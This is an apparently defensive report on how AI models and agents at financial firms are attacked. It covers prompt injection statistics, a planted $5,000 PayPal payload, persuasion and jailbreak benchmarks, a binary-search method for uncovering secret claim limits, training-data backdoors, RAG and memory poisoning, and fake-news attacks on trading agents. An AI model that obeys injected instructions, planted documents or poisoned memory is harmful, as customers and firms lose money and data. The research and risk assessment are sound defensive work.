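The success rate of prompt injection depends as much on the task and the tools as on the attacker. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without extra safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. More recent coding results are also low, with Digital Applied (2026) giving 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 against adaptive attacks, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8. An insurer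 whose supplier quotes only coding results would still want a test in which the agent reads claim files, because coding results don't measure the risk in that work.

The software that connects a model to its tools can add weaknesses. In May 2026 Microsoft disclosed two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its framework for building agents, that a test of the model alone would have missed. Cross explains that an injection could run unauthorised code by exploiting the way the framework turned the model's output into tool calls.

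Tests also differ in what they count as success. Alizadeh and colleagues counted a leak of any sensitive item, so an address counted as much as a password. FinVault requires a breach in the simulated business system. If a misleading sentence in a chat and a completed transfer each counted as one success, the success rate would be a poor guide to how much money a bank could lose.

Finally, an attack success rate means little without a measure of how well the agent still does its job, because an agent that refuses every request has a rate of zero but is useless. Alizadeh and colleagues compared four defences on GPT-4o, and three of them reduced the share of ordinary banking tasks the agent completed. The exception was a separate detector that scanned tool outputs. In AgentDojo's earlier tests, some defences made the agent better at ordinary tasks, so the effect seems to depend on the combination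 of task, attack and defence.

Attacks can also do damage when they fail. In tests by Alizadeh and colleagues, most models completed fewer of the customer's own tasks when under attack, with the completion rate falling by 15 to 50 percentage points. That could be enough for someone who only wants to disrupt an insurer's claims service. FinVault includes 107 legitimate requests to measure how often a defence blocks honest customers. A claims department would want to see that rate alongside the attack success rate, because staff have to handle every file the system wrongly stops.

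### One attempt and two hundred

Even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed, an attacker who keeps trying can have a high chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^200). The chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt. If the success rate per attempt falls to 0.1%, the chance over 200 attempts is about 18%. One per cent is a realistic starting figure. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Anthropic reported it for an adaptive attacker who combined several known techniques, and it represents "meaningful risk" that still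 needs attention.

Independence is a strong assumption, however. A 1% average could come from a system in which every attempt has a 1% chance of success, or from one in which 99 out of 100 situations are completely safe and the hundredth always fails. In the second case, an attacker who makes 200 attempts in one randomly chosen situation still has only a 1% chance of success. Real systems lie between these extremes, because some tasks and models resist nearly every attack while others fail quickly.

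Published results show how much the number of attempts matters. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's success rates for that model after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. VentureBeat gives the rate for Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts to control it through a screen, with no safeguards in place. In FinVault, the eight techniques for each vulnerability can stand in for eight attempts. The last column of the table applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

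| Test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a screen | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in FinVault | 6.7% | 8 | 26.2% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in FinVault | 7.4% | 8 | 20.6% | 46% |

In every row, the measured rate is lower than the rate calculated for independent attempts. For Opus 4.5, the gap grows from less than 5 percentage points after 10 attempts to about 36 after 100. For Opus 4.6, independent attempts would have reached 78.6% by the eighth try, but the real campaign needed 200. The 87% calculated above is therefore probably too high for an attacker who keeps trying the same target. But the measured rates still rise far above the single-attempt rate, which is therefore misleading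 on its own.

FinVault also shows that the two ways of counting can rank models differently. Slightly fewer attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 than against Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the successful attacks on Haiku were spread over more vulnerabilities. Haiku therefore looks a little safer than Sonnet against an attacker who has one try, but less safe against one who can try all eight techniques.

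The real risk is higher when an attacker learns from each failure, because later attempts may be more likely to succeed than the first. A successful injection can also spread, creating new attempts without further work from the attacker. Cross reports that OpenAI's testers, working in simulated environments, found injections that made an agent copy them into its emails, files and Slack posts, where other agents could read them.

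Other factors lower the success rate, at least when an attacker keeps trying the same target. A bank can notice a stranger who sends one customer 200 unusual transfers and block the account. A claimant who submits dozens of claims for the same car will attract attention even if nobody suspects prompt injection.

Fraudsters can avoid this problem by spreading their attempts across many customers. In the bunq demonstration, an attack cost €0.02, so sending the same transfer to 1,000 customers would cost €20. If all 1,000 then asked about their transactions and each attack had a 1% chance of working, the attacker could expect ten successes. That average holds even if the attempts are correlated, but the actual number could then be far from ten. If all the customers use the same assistant, for example, the same wording might work on nearly all of them or almost none.

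### The $5,000 payment instruction

In 2026, reports began circulating in the financial industry about hidden text with instructions for AI agents to make a $5,000 payment. PowerDMARC, an email security company, presented the text as evidence that hackers were putting injections into routine documents to take over financial AI assistants.

PowerDMARC traces the text to the security company Forcepoint, which published it on 23 April 2026. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Forcepoint researcher Mayur Sewani describes how the company's X-Labs team found ten sets of malicious instructions on publicly accessible websites. One contained the details of a complete PayPal transaction, with steps for an agent that could make payments. Others tried to steal API keys or run commands on a developer's computer. The discovery wasn't an attack on a particular bank, and PowerDMARC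 extended the finding to routine documents.

According to PowerDMARC, Sewani regarded the payment text as ready for use rather than a harmless research probe. That doesn't show that any agent obeyed it, and the threat-monitoring service OffSeq listed no confirmed active exploitation in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. Sewani also noted, in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, that an agent's privileges limit the harm: "A browser AI that can only summarize is low-risk".

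Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had already reported injections on live websites. VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* dates that work to 3 March 2026 and reports 22 techniques for building the hidden text. Unit 42 also described what it considered the first observed case of someone using injection to get an advert past an AI reviewer. An insurance claimant might try the same method to get a document past an AI check.

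Google's researchers found both serious and trivial attempts. The examples in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* range from trying to make an AI agent write like a bird to trying to steal data and delete a user's files. Some website owners only wanted AI summaries to remind readers to check the facts. A raw count of web injections would include all of these, so it would be a poor measure of financial crime.

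These searches show that people are trying prompt injection outside the laboratory. They can't show how often it succeeds, because a researcher who finds hidden text on a website usually doesn't know which agents visited it or what they did afterwards. Finding out would require records from the firms that run the agents.

### Incidents and losses at financial firms

Surveys of financial firms come closer to measuring this, but they usually cover something much broader. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, 20% of financial firms reported AI-related incidents and another 21% were unsure whether they had had one. If every firm that answered "no" was right, the share with an incident is between 20% and 41%. Data leakage was a concern for 61%.

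The 20% can't serve as a rate of successful prompt injection, because an AI-related incident could be an employee pasting customer data into a public chatbot, with no attacker involved. The 61% measures worry rather than how often data leaked. The 21% may be the most useful number for a bank judging the evidence, because it suggests that many firms couldn't recognise an incident or had no reliable record of one.

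Security researchers have shown that prompt injection works in widely used office products. Cross describes EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot identified in mid-2025, which let an email with hidden text extract confidential data without the user clicking on anything. PowerDMARC describes a later attack, Reprompt, which the security company Varonis published in January 2026. It needed one click on a Copilot link, and Microsoft patched the vulnerability quickly. Many banks use Microsoft's office software, but these findings aren't evidence that criminals have used either attack against a bank.

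Reliable loss totals are harder to find than working attacks. Cross gives an average cost of $5.89 million for a breach caused by prompt injection and credits it to IBM, but doesn't name the IBM report or the number of breaches behind it. Without a document that explains the calculation, the figure isn't reliable enough to use in a risk assessment. The same article mentions $40 million that attackers took from Step Finance, a cryptocurrency business, in January 2026. They compromised executives' devices, and no AI agent was involved, so the sum doesn't belong in a total for prompt injection.

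Prompt injection appears to have caused very few confirmed losses at banks and insurers. The attacks on bunq's assistant and on Positive Security's bank were tests, and the hidden PayPal instruction has no known victim. Two explanations are plausible, and both may be partly true.

Successful attacks may go unrecognised or unreported. A manipulated AI agent uses its own legitimate access, so the payment it makes looks like any other in the bank's records. If an AI claims agent pays €800 too much after reading a false invoice, the insurer may record an error or ordinary fraud, or may never notice. Investigators would need the exact text that the model read, which a firm can't recover if it stores only the final decision. When an assistant shows a customer a false login page, the loss may be counted as phishing. Firms also have reasons to keep quiet about incidents they do recognise, since publicity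 could damage customers' trust and show other criminals what works.

The other explanation is that few attacks have succeeded so far. Many financial AI systems still only summarise or recommend, and a person approves the result. Criminals can already make money from fake invoices and stolen passwords, and may see little reason to learn a less dependable method. That could change as firms let agents make more payments themselves. The lack of reported losses comes mostly from a period when few agents could send money without a person checking, so it is weak evidence of what will happen when more of them can.

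## How can people misuse a model through its ordinary interface?

Suppose a customer keeps asking a bank's assistant to waive a fee until it agrees. She has sent only messages that customers are allowed to send, without hiding an instruction in a document or breaking into anything. Other people can misuse the same chat box, form or API to learn a secret limit, copy a model or run up a bill. Researchers have tested persuasion most thoroughly, and there is much less evidence on copying and data recovery at financial firms.

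### Talking a service agent into a concession

Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, tested how often customer-service assistants agree to things they shouldn't. The benchmark has 100 scripted messages across ten kinds of business, including a bank, an airline and a hotel, asking for things like waived fees, free upgrades and other people's records. Five models replied, and two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, also scored every reply from 0 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counted as a success for the customer.

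Misuse attempts succeeded against the airline assistant in about 56% of cases, against the hotel assistant in 28%, and against the bank, car dealer and shopping hotline assistants in roughly 13% to 17%. After adjustment for the type of business and the judge, the success rate was 26.5% against DeepSeek v3.2, 22.5% against GPT-5, 14.0% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% against GPT-4o and 6.5% against Claude Opus 4.1. Splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces was the most successful technique, at 26%. Telling the assistant to forget its rules worked about 10% of the time.

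The bank figure is weak evidence about financial losses. With ten scripts per business and five models, it amounts to seven or eight replies out of 50. The assistants had no tools, and a score of 4 included replies that promised something the assistant could not deliver. The judges scored how far the assistant agreed with the customer, not how much harm would follow. The invented bank's system prompt mentioned caps on fee waivers but never gave an amount, so the model had no specific limit to enforce.

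Other features of the test could make the rate too low. Zhang scored only the first reply, but a real customer can keep arguing. Many of the scripts were also crude, with encoded text or claims of special authority that a bank's filters might catch. The 13–17% rate therefore shows that a bank's chatbot can be too agreeable, but it doesn't measure how often the chatbot would give money away. Even an empty promise can be costly. If an insurer's assistant wrongly tells a customer that her policy covers flood damage, she may rely on that answer and use a screenshot of it to support a complaint.

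*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, fills some of these gaps. It simulates a shop whose agent has 33 tools, a database it can change and a written policy. An AI-simulated customer, who can't see the policy, tells a plausible story and changes tactics when the agent resists. In one scenario, the customer wants a refund put on a new gift card and emailed to an outside address without the required approval. Every action the customer seeks breaks an explicit rule given to the agent.

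The table shows how often the agents failed. In the plain version, the simulated customer had the same goal but no prepared story or tactics. In the last column, the customer first made an honest, unrelated request in the same conversation.

| Model | Plain attempt | Story and tactics | After an honest request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12% | 28% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 34% | 51% |
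| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22% | 36% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17% | 42% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29% | 47% | 64% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 23% | 48% | 64% |

Hashemi Rad and colleagues attribute the last increase to rapport from the honest request. They also checked simpler explanations and found that conversations of similar length without the honest request led to fewer failures in the two models they compared. Sending the agent the whole policy again before the attack barely changed the failure rate, which was 50% without the reminder and 51% with it.

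These failure rates may be higher than the rates of improper refunds, because an agent also failed if it resisted the customer but then didn't complete the permitted alternative, such as a refund to an existing gift card. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, and the test covers only retail. But the gift-card scenario has an obvious counterpart in insurance, where a claimant asks the agent to send a payout to a new bank account.

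Real customers may know more than the simulated one. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) had already tested agents against a simulated customer who knows the rules. To play this customer, one AI agent picks out the relevant rules and another plans a way around them, for instance to cancel a flight booking that isn't eligible. A bank's customers fall somewhere between the two simulated customers, since fee schedules and policy wordings are public but the rules for goodwill payments usually aren't.

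### Jailbreaking a financial assistant

Some users want forbidden information rather than a concession. For *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) wrote 989 prompts about money laundering, insurance fraud, fake loan applications and similar subjects. They tested the prompts on nine models with published weights and used three other models as judges. A jailbreak counted as successful if at least two judges found usable instructions for wrongdoing in the response.

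Between 53% and 92% of prompts succeeded on the first try, depending on the model. When a prompt failed, an attacking model rewrote it using the judges' feedback. By the fifth round, success rates had risen to between 80% and 99.5%, and the answers tended to become more detailed and more harmful. Changing the randomness of the models' answers shifted the first-try rate by at most 5 percentage points, so a bank can't expect that setting to fix the problem.

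Dimino and colleagues conclude that models usually recognise openly harmful requests but have difficulty recognising financial misconduct presented as legal or professional work. A question about arranging transactions to avoid scrutiny can sound as if it comes from a compliance officer, and compliance officers in banks do sometimes ask such questions.

The test's set-up makes the percentages a poor estimate for a bank's assistant. The system prompt told the models to play a former "black-hat trader" who explains financial crimes without moral judgement, whereas a bank would tell its assistant to stick to banking. The judges also read the models' intermediate reasoning, which a bank's customers might never see. The largest model had 72 billion parameters, so the test doesn't cover the leading commercial models. The results are more relevant to a firm that runs a small model on its own computers,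 as some do to control costs and data.

A jailbroken bank assistant may add little to the general advice on money laundering that a fraudster can find elsewhere. The danger is greater when the assistant's context window contains the bank's own fraud rules or review limits. The bank can also face embarrassment, or questions from its supervisor, if a customer publishes a jailbroken conversation.

### Finding a hidden limit with ten questions

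An attacker doesn't need a model to disclose a rule if its decisions reveal the rule indirectly. Suppose an insurer automatically pays claims up to a secret limit, which is one of 1,000 possible amounts: €10, €20, and so on up to €10,000. It sends larger claims to a handler. A fraudster can find the limit by halving the range each time:

1. The fraudster submits a claim for €5,000. If the system pays it automatically, the limit is at least €5,000. If the claim goes to a handler, the limit is lower.
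2. Suppose it goes to a handler. The next claim is for about €2,500, which again splits the remaining amounts roughly in half.
3. The fraudster repeats this until one amount is left.

Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of possibilities, so *k* answers can distinguish at most 2^*k* values. Ten are enough here because 2^10 is 1,024. Three answers narrow the limit to about 125 possible amounts, which may be enough for the fraudster to choose a sum that is likely to go through.

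Finding an insurer's automatic approval limit by submitting ten claims is slow and risky. But if the insurer's assistant answers hypothetical questions about whether a claim would need review, a fraudster can find the limit in minutes without submitting any claims. If the assistant replies that €5,000 is €1,300 over the limit, the fraudster learns from one question that the limit is €3,700.

A rate limit, which caps how many requests someone can make in a given period, does little to stop this. A limit of 100 questions an hour still allows ten complete searches. A limit of one claim a month would slow down a single policyholder, but ten people working together could each submit one and share the answers.

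The insurer can instead make each answer less useful. It can refuse hypothetical questions about its limits, change the limit from time to time, or send some small claims to a handler at random. With random checks, a review no longer proves that a claim was over the limit, but an automatic payment still shows that the amount was low enough. The checks also delay some honest customers.

### Copying a model or recovering its training data

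The same reasoning applies to copying a decision model. A simple credit model might multiply each of 20 facts about an applicant by a weight and add the results to a fixed starting value, which makes 21 unknown numbers. If the lender displays the exact score, a competitor can submit 21 suitably varied applications and solve the resulting equations for all 21 numbers. If the lender displays only "approved" or "declined", each application reveals at most one bit of information, so the competitor needs many more applications.

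Real credit models are usually more complicated, but rounding a score into broad bands still makes copying harder. An insurer can't round its prices this way, because customers need exact quotes. A competitor that requests enough quotes for invented drivers can train its own model to predict the insurer's prices. Rate limits are more useful against this attack, because collecting 100,000 quotes is slow and expensive if each account can request only a few a day, though attackers can open or buy more accounts.

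An attacker can copy an LLM in a similar way by collecting questions and answers and training another model on them. The copy may reproduce the assistant's style and some of its rules, but it won't contain the customer records the original looked up. A bank that rents its model has less to lose, since a competitor can rent the same one. Cases of copying at financial firms are hard to find, and none of the seventeen attack types in the survey by Zeng and colleagues has copying a model as its end goal.

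Attackers can also query a model to extract information about its training data. FS-ISAC's *Combating Threats and Reducing Risks Posed by AI* (2024) describes three methods. A model can memorise rare strings such as credit card numbers, and an attacker may get it to repeat them by asking the right questions. In membership inference, the attacker tries to learn whether a particular record was in the training data. Knowing this can be harmful even without the record's contents, for example if a health insurer trained the model only on claims for one illness. In model inversion, the attacker repeatedly adjusts an input to reconstruct something close to the original data.

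FS-ISAC gives no success rates for any of these. The risk depends first on what data the firm used to train the model. If a bank never trained its model on customer files, the model can't have memorised balances from them, even if the bank's assistant fetches balances when customers ask. A firm that trained its model on years of claims correspondence has more reason to test for leaks.

### Getting past fraud, credit and claims models

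Fraud and credit models turn facts about a transaction or applicant into a score, and a small change to those facts can move a case across the cut-off. A card thief might switch to a smaller purchase at a busier time of day. Both purchases are correctly formatted, and the bank's fraud model scores each one only on its details.

An attacker who has the model can calculate which input affects the score most and change that one. Some methods do this in a single step, while others make many small changes and check the result after each. The survey by Zeng and colleagues includes attacks that change only a few of a fraud detector's inputs, and attacks on models that read company accounts. False accounts still have to balance, so a company that invents sales may also have to invent money that customers owe it.

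Attackers usually don't have the bank's model, but they can practise on a substitute trained for the same task. Input changes that fool the substitute sometimes also fool the original, because both models have learned similar patterns. Attackers can also build a substitute by querying the bank's model repeatedly to make a rough copy, so copying is a concern even if no competitor wants the model.

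An attacker can change only some of a model's inputs. A thief can choose the amount and the shop, for example, but not the age of the stolen account. Tests that let the attacker change everything therefore exaggerate the danger. Zeng and colleagues point out that researchers also still test many defences on simplified benchmarks instead of in working financial systems. It is also hard to say where misuse begins. A mortgage applicant can improve his score honestly by paying off a credit card before he applies, or fraudulently by inventing a salary.

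### Stolen keys and large bills

When a bank's software calls a rented model, it identifies itself with an API key, a secret string much like a password. Anyone who steals the key can send requests that look like the bank's own, and the bank pays for them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for such credentials and victims who faced hundreds of thousands of dollars in fraudulent charges.

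*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some cases. At that rate, a firm that checks its bill once a month would find out far too late. The victims included financial firms, retailers, technology companies and transport companies, so the largest bills may not have been at banks.

Criminals were already selling stolen access to AI in 2024, when FS-ISAC noted that chatbots such as FraudGPT, which sellers advertised as custom-built, tended to pass requests to public models through stolen accounts. A thief with a bank's API key can also use up the bank's quota and leave its own assistant unable to answer customers. The key may not give access to customer data, but this depends on what the provider stores and what else the key unlocks.

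Rate limits work well against this kind of theft. A hard daily spending cap limits the loss even if nobody notices the theft, although the bank's assistant may stop working when it reaches the cap. Giving each application its own key keeps one theft from shutting them all down.

People without a key can also raise the bill. Hashemi Rad and colleagues mention a "sponge" attack, in which a reworded request still gets the right answer but makes the agent call its tools more often than necessary.

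### Staff who paste client data into other tools

Employees can leak data without attacking anything. *A bank breaks its silence on its shadow-AI breach* (Pape, 2026) reports that an employee of CB Financial Services, a US banking company, uploaded customer data to an AI app that the bank hadn't authorised. "Shadow AI" means AI tools that staff use without their employer's approval. The bank said it contacted the app's vendor before a model could train on the data.

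The timing mattered because a vendor can delete an uploaded file but can't simply remove one customer's data from a model already trained on it. FS-ISAC explains that the only way to be sure the data is gone is to retrain the whole model, which is very expensive.

The problem seems to be growing. Palmer (2026), in *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year*, reports a 93% increase in employees attempting to upload sensitive data. The figure covers businesses in general and counts attempts, some of which may have failed. It could also partly reflect the rapid growth in AI use at work. Limits on the bank's own model don't help, because the employee is using an outside one. An approved tool that does the same job might help, since it removes much of the reason to use the outside model.

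### What the logs would have to show

Misuse is hard to detect because honest customers also complain, ask again after a refusal, compare quotes and submit several small claims after a bad winter. In TACT-Bench, the improper refund differs from the permitted one mainly in where the money goes.

Misuse is even harder to detect when it is rare. Suppose an assistant has 100,000 conversations a day and 100 of them are misuse. A detector that catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 1% of honest conversations would produce 90 correct alerts and 999 false ones. About eleven in twelve alerts would be about honest customers, and staff would soon stop taking them seriously.

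Logs that connect requests over time and across accounts give investigators a better chance than judging each message separately.

| Misuse | What a single request looks like | What the logs would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | A complaint or refund request | The whole conversation, every tool call, and the policy in force that day |
| Finding a limit | A small claim | Amounts and outcomes in order, across accounts that share a device or bank account |
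| Copying a model | A question or quote request | Large numbers of unusually varied requests from linked accounts |
| Evading a fraud model | A normal purchase | Similar attempts that the model declined shortly before |
| Stolen key | A valid API call | Which key sent it, from where, and how its cost compares with normal use |
| Unapproved tool | A visit to a website | Uploads from work devices, since the bank's AI logs would contain nothing |

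Investigators need the whole conversation because agents in TACT-Bench failed more often after an honest request. An investigator who saw only the messages about the refund would miss the beginning of the attack. But complete logs also contain names, balances and medical details, so the firm has to protect them as carefully as the original records.

### Is this just old fraud in a new channel?

Much of this misuse predates chatbots. Customers talked call-centre staff into refunds, claimants learned which claim amounts drew scrutiny, and employees emailed client lists to their private accounts. None of the three persuasion and jailbreak benchmarks above compared models with human staff, so they can't show that a bank's assistant is easier to fool than the person it replaces.

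Some misuse has no close human equivalent, however. Nobody can copy a claims handler by asking 100,000 questions, and a call-centre worker is unlikely to recite a card number from a file read years ago. Misuse of a model can also happen on a larger scale. A story that deceives one employee may fail on the next, who might also warn colleagues. But a bank's customers all talk to the same model, so a story that works once can spread online and work for many others until the bank notices.

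Existing controls, such as limits on what an agent may grant without approval, still help, but a firm may have to adjust them. If a bank lets staff waive up to €25 per call, a call centre that takes 400 calls a day can waive at most €10,000 a day. With the same limit, an assistant that handles 40,000 conversations a day could waive €1 million.

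## How can a model's outputs be poisoned?

An outsider can poison a model's outputs by tampering with its sources or with the answer itself, so that an honest employee who asks an ordinary question gets an answer the outsider chose. Unlike the attacks described so far, this often works without giving the model an instruction or a persuasive request.

| Point of tampering | Who can reach it | How long the effect lasts | How a firm might notice |
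|---|---|---|---|
| Training and fine-tuning data | Anyone who publishes on the web, labelling contractors, staff | Until someone retrains or replaces the model | Checks on the data, or a test that happens to contain the trigger |
| Document store | Staff, suppliers, outsiders whose pages the firm collects | Until someone removes the document, or longer if its content has spread | A wrong answer leads back to a document nobody can vouch for |
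| An agent's memory | Anyone whose text or link the assistant opens | Until someone deletes the note | Someone reads the stored notes |
| Tool results and feeds | Data vendors, publishers, people who post news | Minutes to days, though a trade or payment may be final | A second source disagrees |
| Output in transit | Staff and intruders with access to the connecting software | Until someone finds the tampering | The model's log and the next system's record differ |

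### Training and fine-tuning data

LLM developers train their models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of that text, which would make large models very hard to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested this assumption. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

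The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then random tokens. The aim was to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after the trigger, which in this case was writing gibberish.

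The backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, and for a bank it would mostly be a nuisance. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether 250 documents could make an agent approve payments to a particular account, or whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In a smaller experiment, they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. The leading commercial models are almost certainly much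 larger than 13 billion parameters, so the 250-document result may not extend to them.

The fine-tuning results are closer to what a bank or insurer might do itself. Souly and colleagues trained an existing assistant model, Llama 3.1 8B, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. An insurer therefore can't rely on the size of its claims archive to dilute a few hundred bad examples. Employees and the outside contractors who write or label training examples are best placed to add them, though Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied this route less. Ordinary tests would probably miss the backdoor, because the poisoned model behaved normally without the trigger.

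Fraud and credit models can also be poisoned during training. Zeng and colleagues describe attacks that relabel fraudulent transactions as legitimate in the training data. Other attacks exploit regular retraining. For example, a fraud ring could make many small purchases that nobody disputes, and the next version of the model might learn to treat that pattern as normal. Some banks may train a shared model by exchanging updates to it instead of customer data. One dishonest participant can send updates skewed too slightly to stand out, until the shared model misses a certain kind of fraud.

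### Document stores and the five places in the context window

A document store is easier to poison than a model because the attacker doesn't have to wait for anyone to train on the planted text. In a typical RAG system, software converts each passage in the store and the user's question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then gives the model the passages whose numbers best match the question's, often five passages.

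A planted document can therefore have a large effect even if it is a tiny share of the store. It has to match the question better than the fifth-best genuine passage, and it then makes up a fifth of what the model reads, however many passages the store holds. Adding a million documents about motor insurance would not protect a question about one haulage company, because they would not rank among the five passages retrieved.

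*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) showed that attackers can corrupt a model's answers by adding false texts to the store it retrieves from. The store held 2,681,468 clean texts. For each targeted question, the attackers added five false ones, or about 0.0002% of the store, and the system gave their chosen wrong answer 97% of the time. One part of each false text resembled the question, so that the system would retrieve it, and the other supported the wrong answer, so that the model would give that answer. The attackers couldn't see the store, the model or the retrieval software, but they had to know roughly what people would ask. In a bank, that may be easy to guess, since credit analysts routinely ask how much a borrower owes.

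Five planted texts can fill all five places in the retrieved results, which makes the test rather easy for the attacker. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, allowed the attacker only one. Their text presented the correct answer as outdated and the false one as the latest information. It succeeded between 84% and 98% of the time on models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations. A single text can succeed partly because few retrieved passages support the right answer. For most of the 50 ordinary questions they examined, fewer than three of the top five passages did so. They also tried a detector that caught 95% of texts with injected instructions but only 10% of theirs, which made a false claim but gave the model no instructions.

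Newer models resist some of these attacks better, but not reliably. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) compared five attacks on eight models, each using one planted document. Success on GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model in the test, ranged from 29% to 91% depending on the attack and the set of questions. The attack that presented the false answer as an update worked best on that model. In the paper's own attack, the planted document names the correct answer and explains why earlier sources were supposedly wrong to give it. Removing that denial cut the attack's average success by about 17 percentage points.

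These percentages probably overstate the harm somewhat. Zhurekbay and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the reply, so a reply that mentioned the wrong answer and rejected it would also count. All three teams used general-knowledge questions, such as the number of episodes in a television series. A credit analyst who has read the accounts is more likely to notice a wrong debt figure than a casual user is to notice a wrong episode count.

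The tests also used simpler retrieval than many firms do. Working systems usually split documents into chunks and use a second model, a reranker, to choose the best of the first results. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) added both steps, and the success rate of PoisonedRAG fell from 84–93% to 12–17%. Splitting had separated the part of the text that resembled the question from the part that misled the model. Nie and colleagues then designed an attack in which each chunk made sense alone, and it succeeded around 90% of the time. Their chunks were at most 512 characters long. Longer chunks would keep a 100-word planted document whole, so splitting would give less protection.

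A larger store can make poisoning harder if the extra documents concern the same subject. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), a study of poisoning in building-rules databases, cites a reproduction of PoisonedRAG in which the attack's success rate fell as the store grew from tens of documents to over a thousand. For a bank, questions about small private companies are probably the most exposed, because few genuine passages compete with the poisoned ones for the five retrieval places.

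### An agent's memory

A false note in an assistant's memory can affect every later conversation, whereas a false document affects only the questions that retrieve it. Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to plant such notes for advertising. They put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites, which open the user's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary of the page and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this as a preference, it may recommend the company weeks later, when the user has forgotten clicking the button.

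Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different prompts of this kind in links from email traffic. They came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including finance. One was an instruction to treat a financial blog as the main source on cryptocurrency and finance. Some of the businesses used free software that generates the buttons. Microsoft calls the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning".

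The report counts attempts but doesn't show how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note or whether anyone bought anything as a result. Microsoft says that success varied by assistant and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier problems in its own Copilot. The financial disasters in the report, such as a business owner putting the firm's reserves into cryptocurrency, are hypothetical.

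Even so, the method would suit someone who wants to influence a bank's choice of supplier or an adviser's choice of fund. Microsoft warns that an assistant that trusts a site may also trust comments that strangers post there, which could let others manipulate it too. Users can usually find a planted note in the assistant's list of saved memories and delete it. Security teams can search emails for AI assistant links containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source".

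An agent that handles claims has no single user who would recognise a strange preference. If it shares one memory across all cases, a note from one claim could affect thousands of others. Poisoned memory can also be hard to spot from an agent's behaviour. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) reports that AgentPoison, a 2024 attack, succeeded with a small amount of poisoned data and left the agent's ordinary behaviour intact.

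### Market news and other tool results

Trading and research agents read news that nobody at the firm wrote or checked, and an attacker can profit from a false story about a listed company within minutes. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes. Wang and Saxena (2026) use this case in *Fake News, Real Crashes* to explain why agents that trade on news are an attractive target. An attacker could sell borrowed shares, publish false bad news about the company, wait for agents to sell, and buy the shares back at a lower price.

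Wang and Saxena tested a simple trading agent on 15 US stocks over about 10,000 simulated decisions. The attacker could only post public text. Injected instructions changed 14% of decisions, while fabricated news changed 62%. The agent's operator had told it to act on news, so a false story gave it a reason to trade without breaking any of its rules. Two stories of about 30 words each worked on all 15 stocks. Removing a named source or an urgent label from such a story cut its success rate from 100% to 0%, even though the claim stayed the same.

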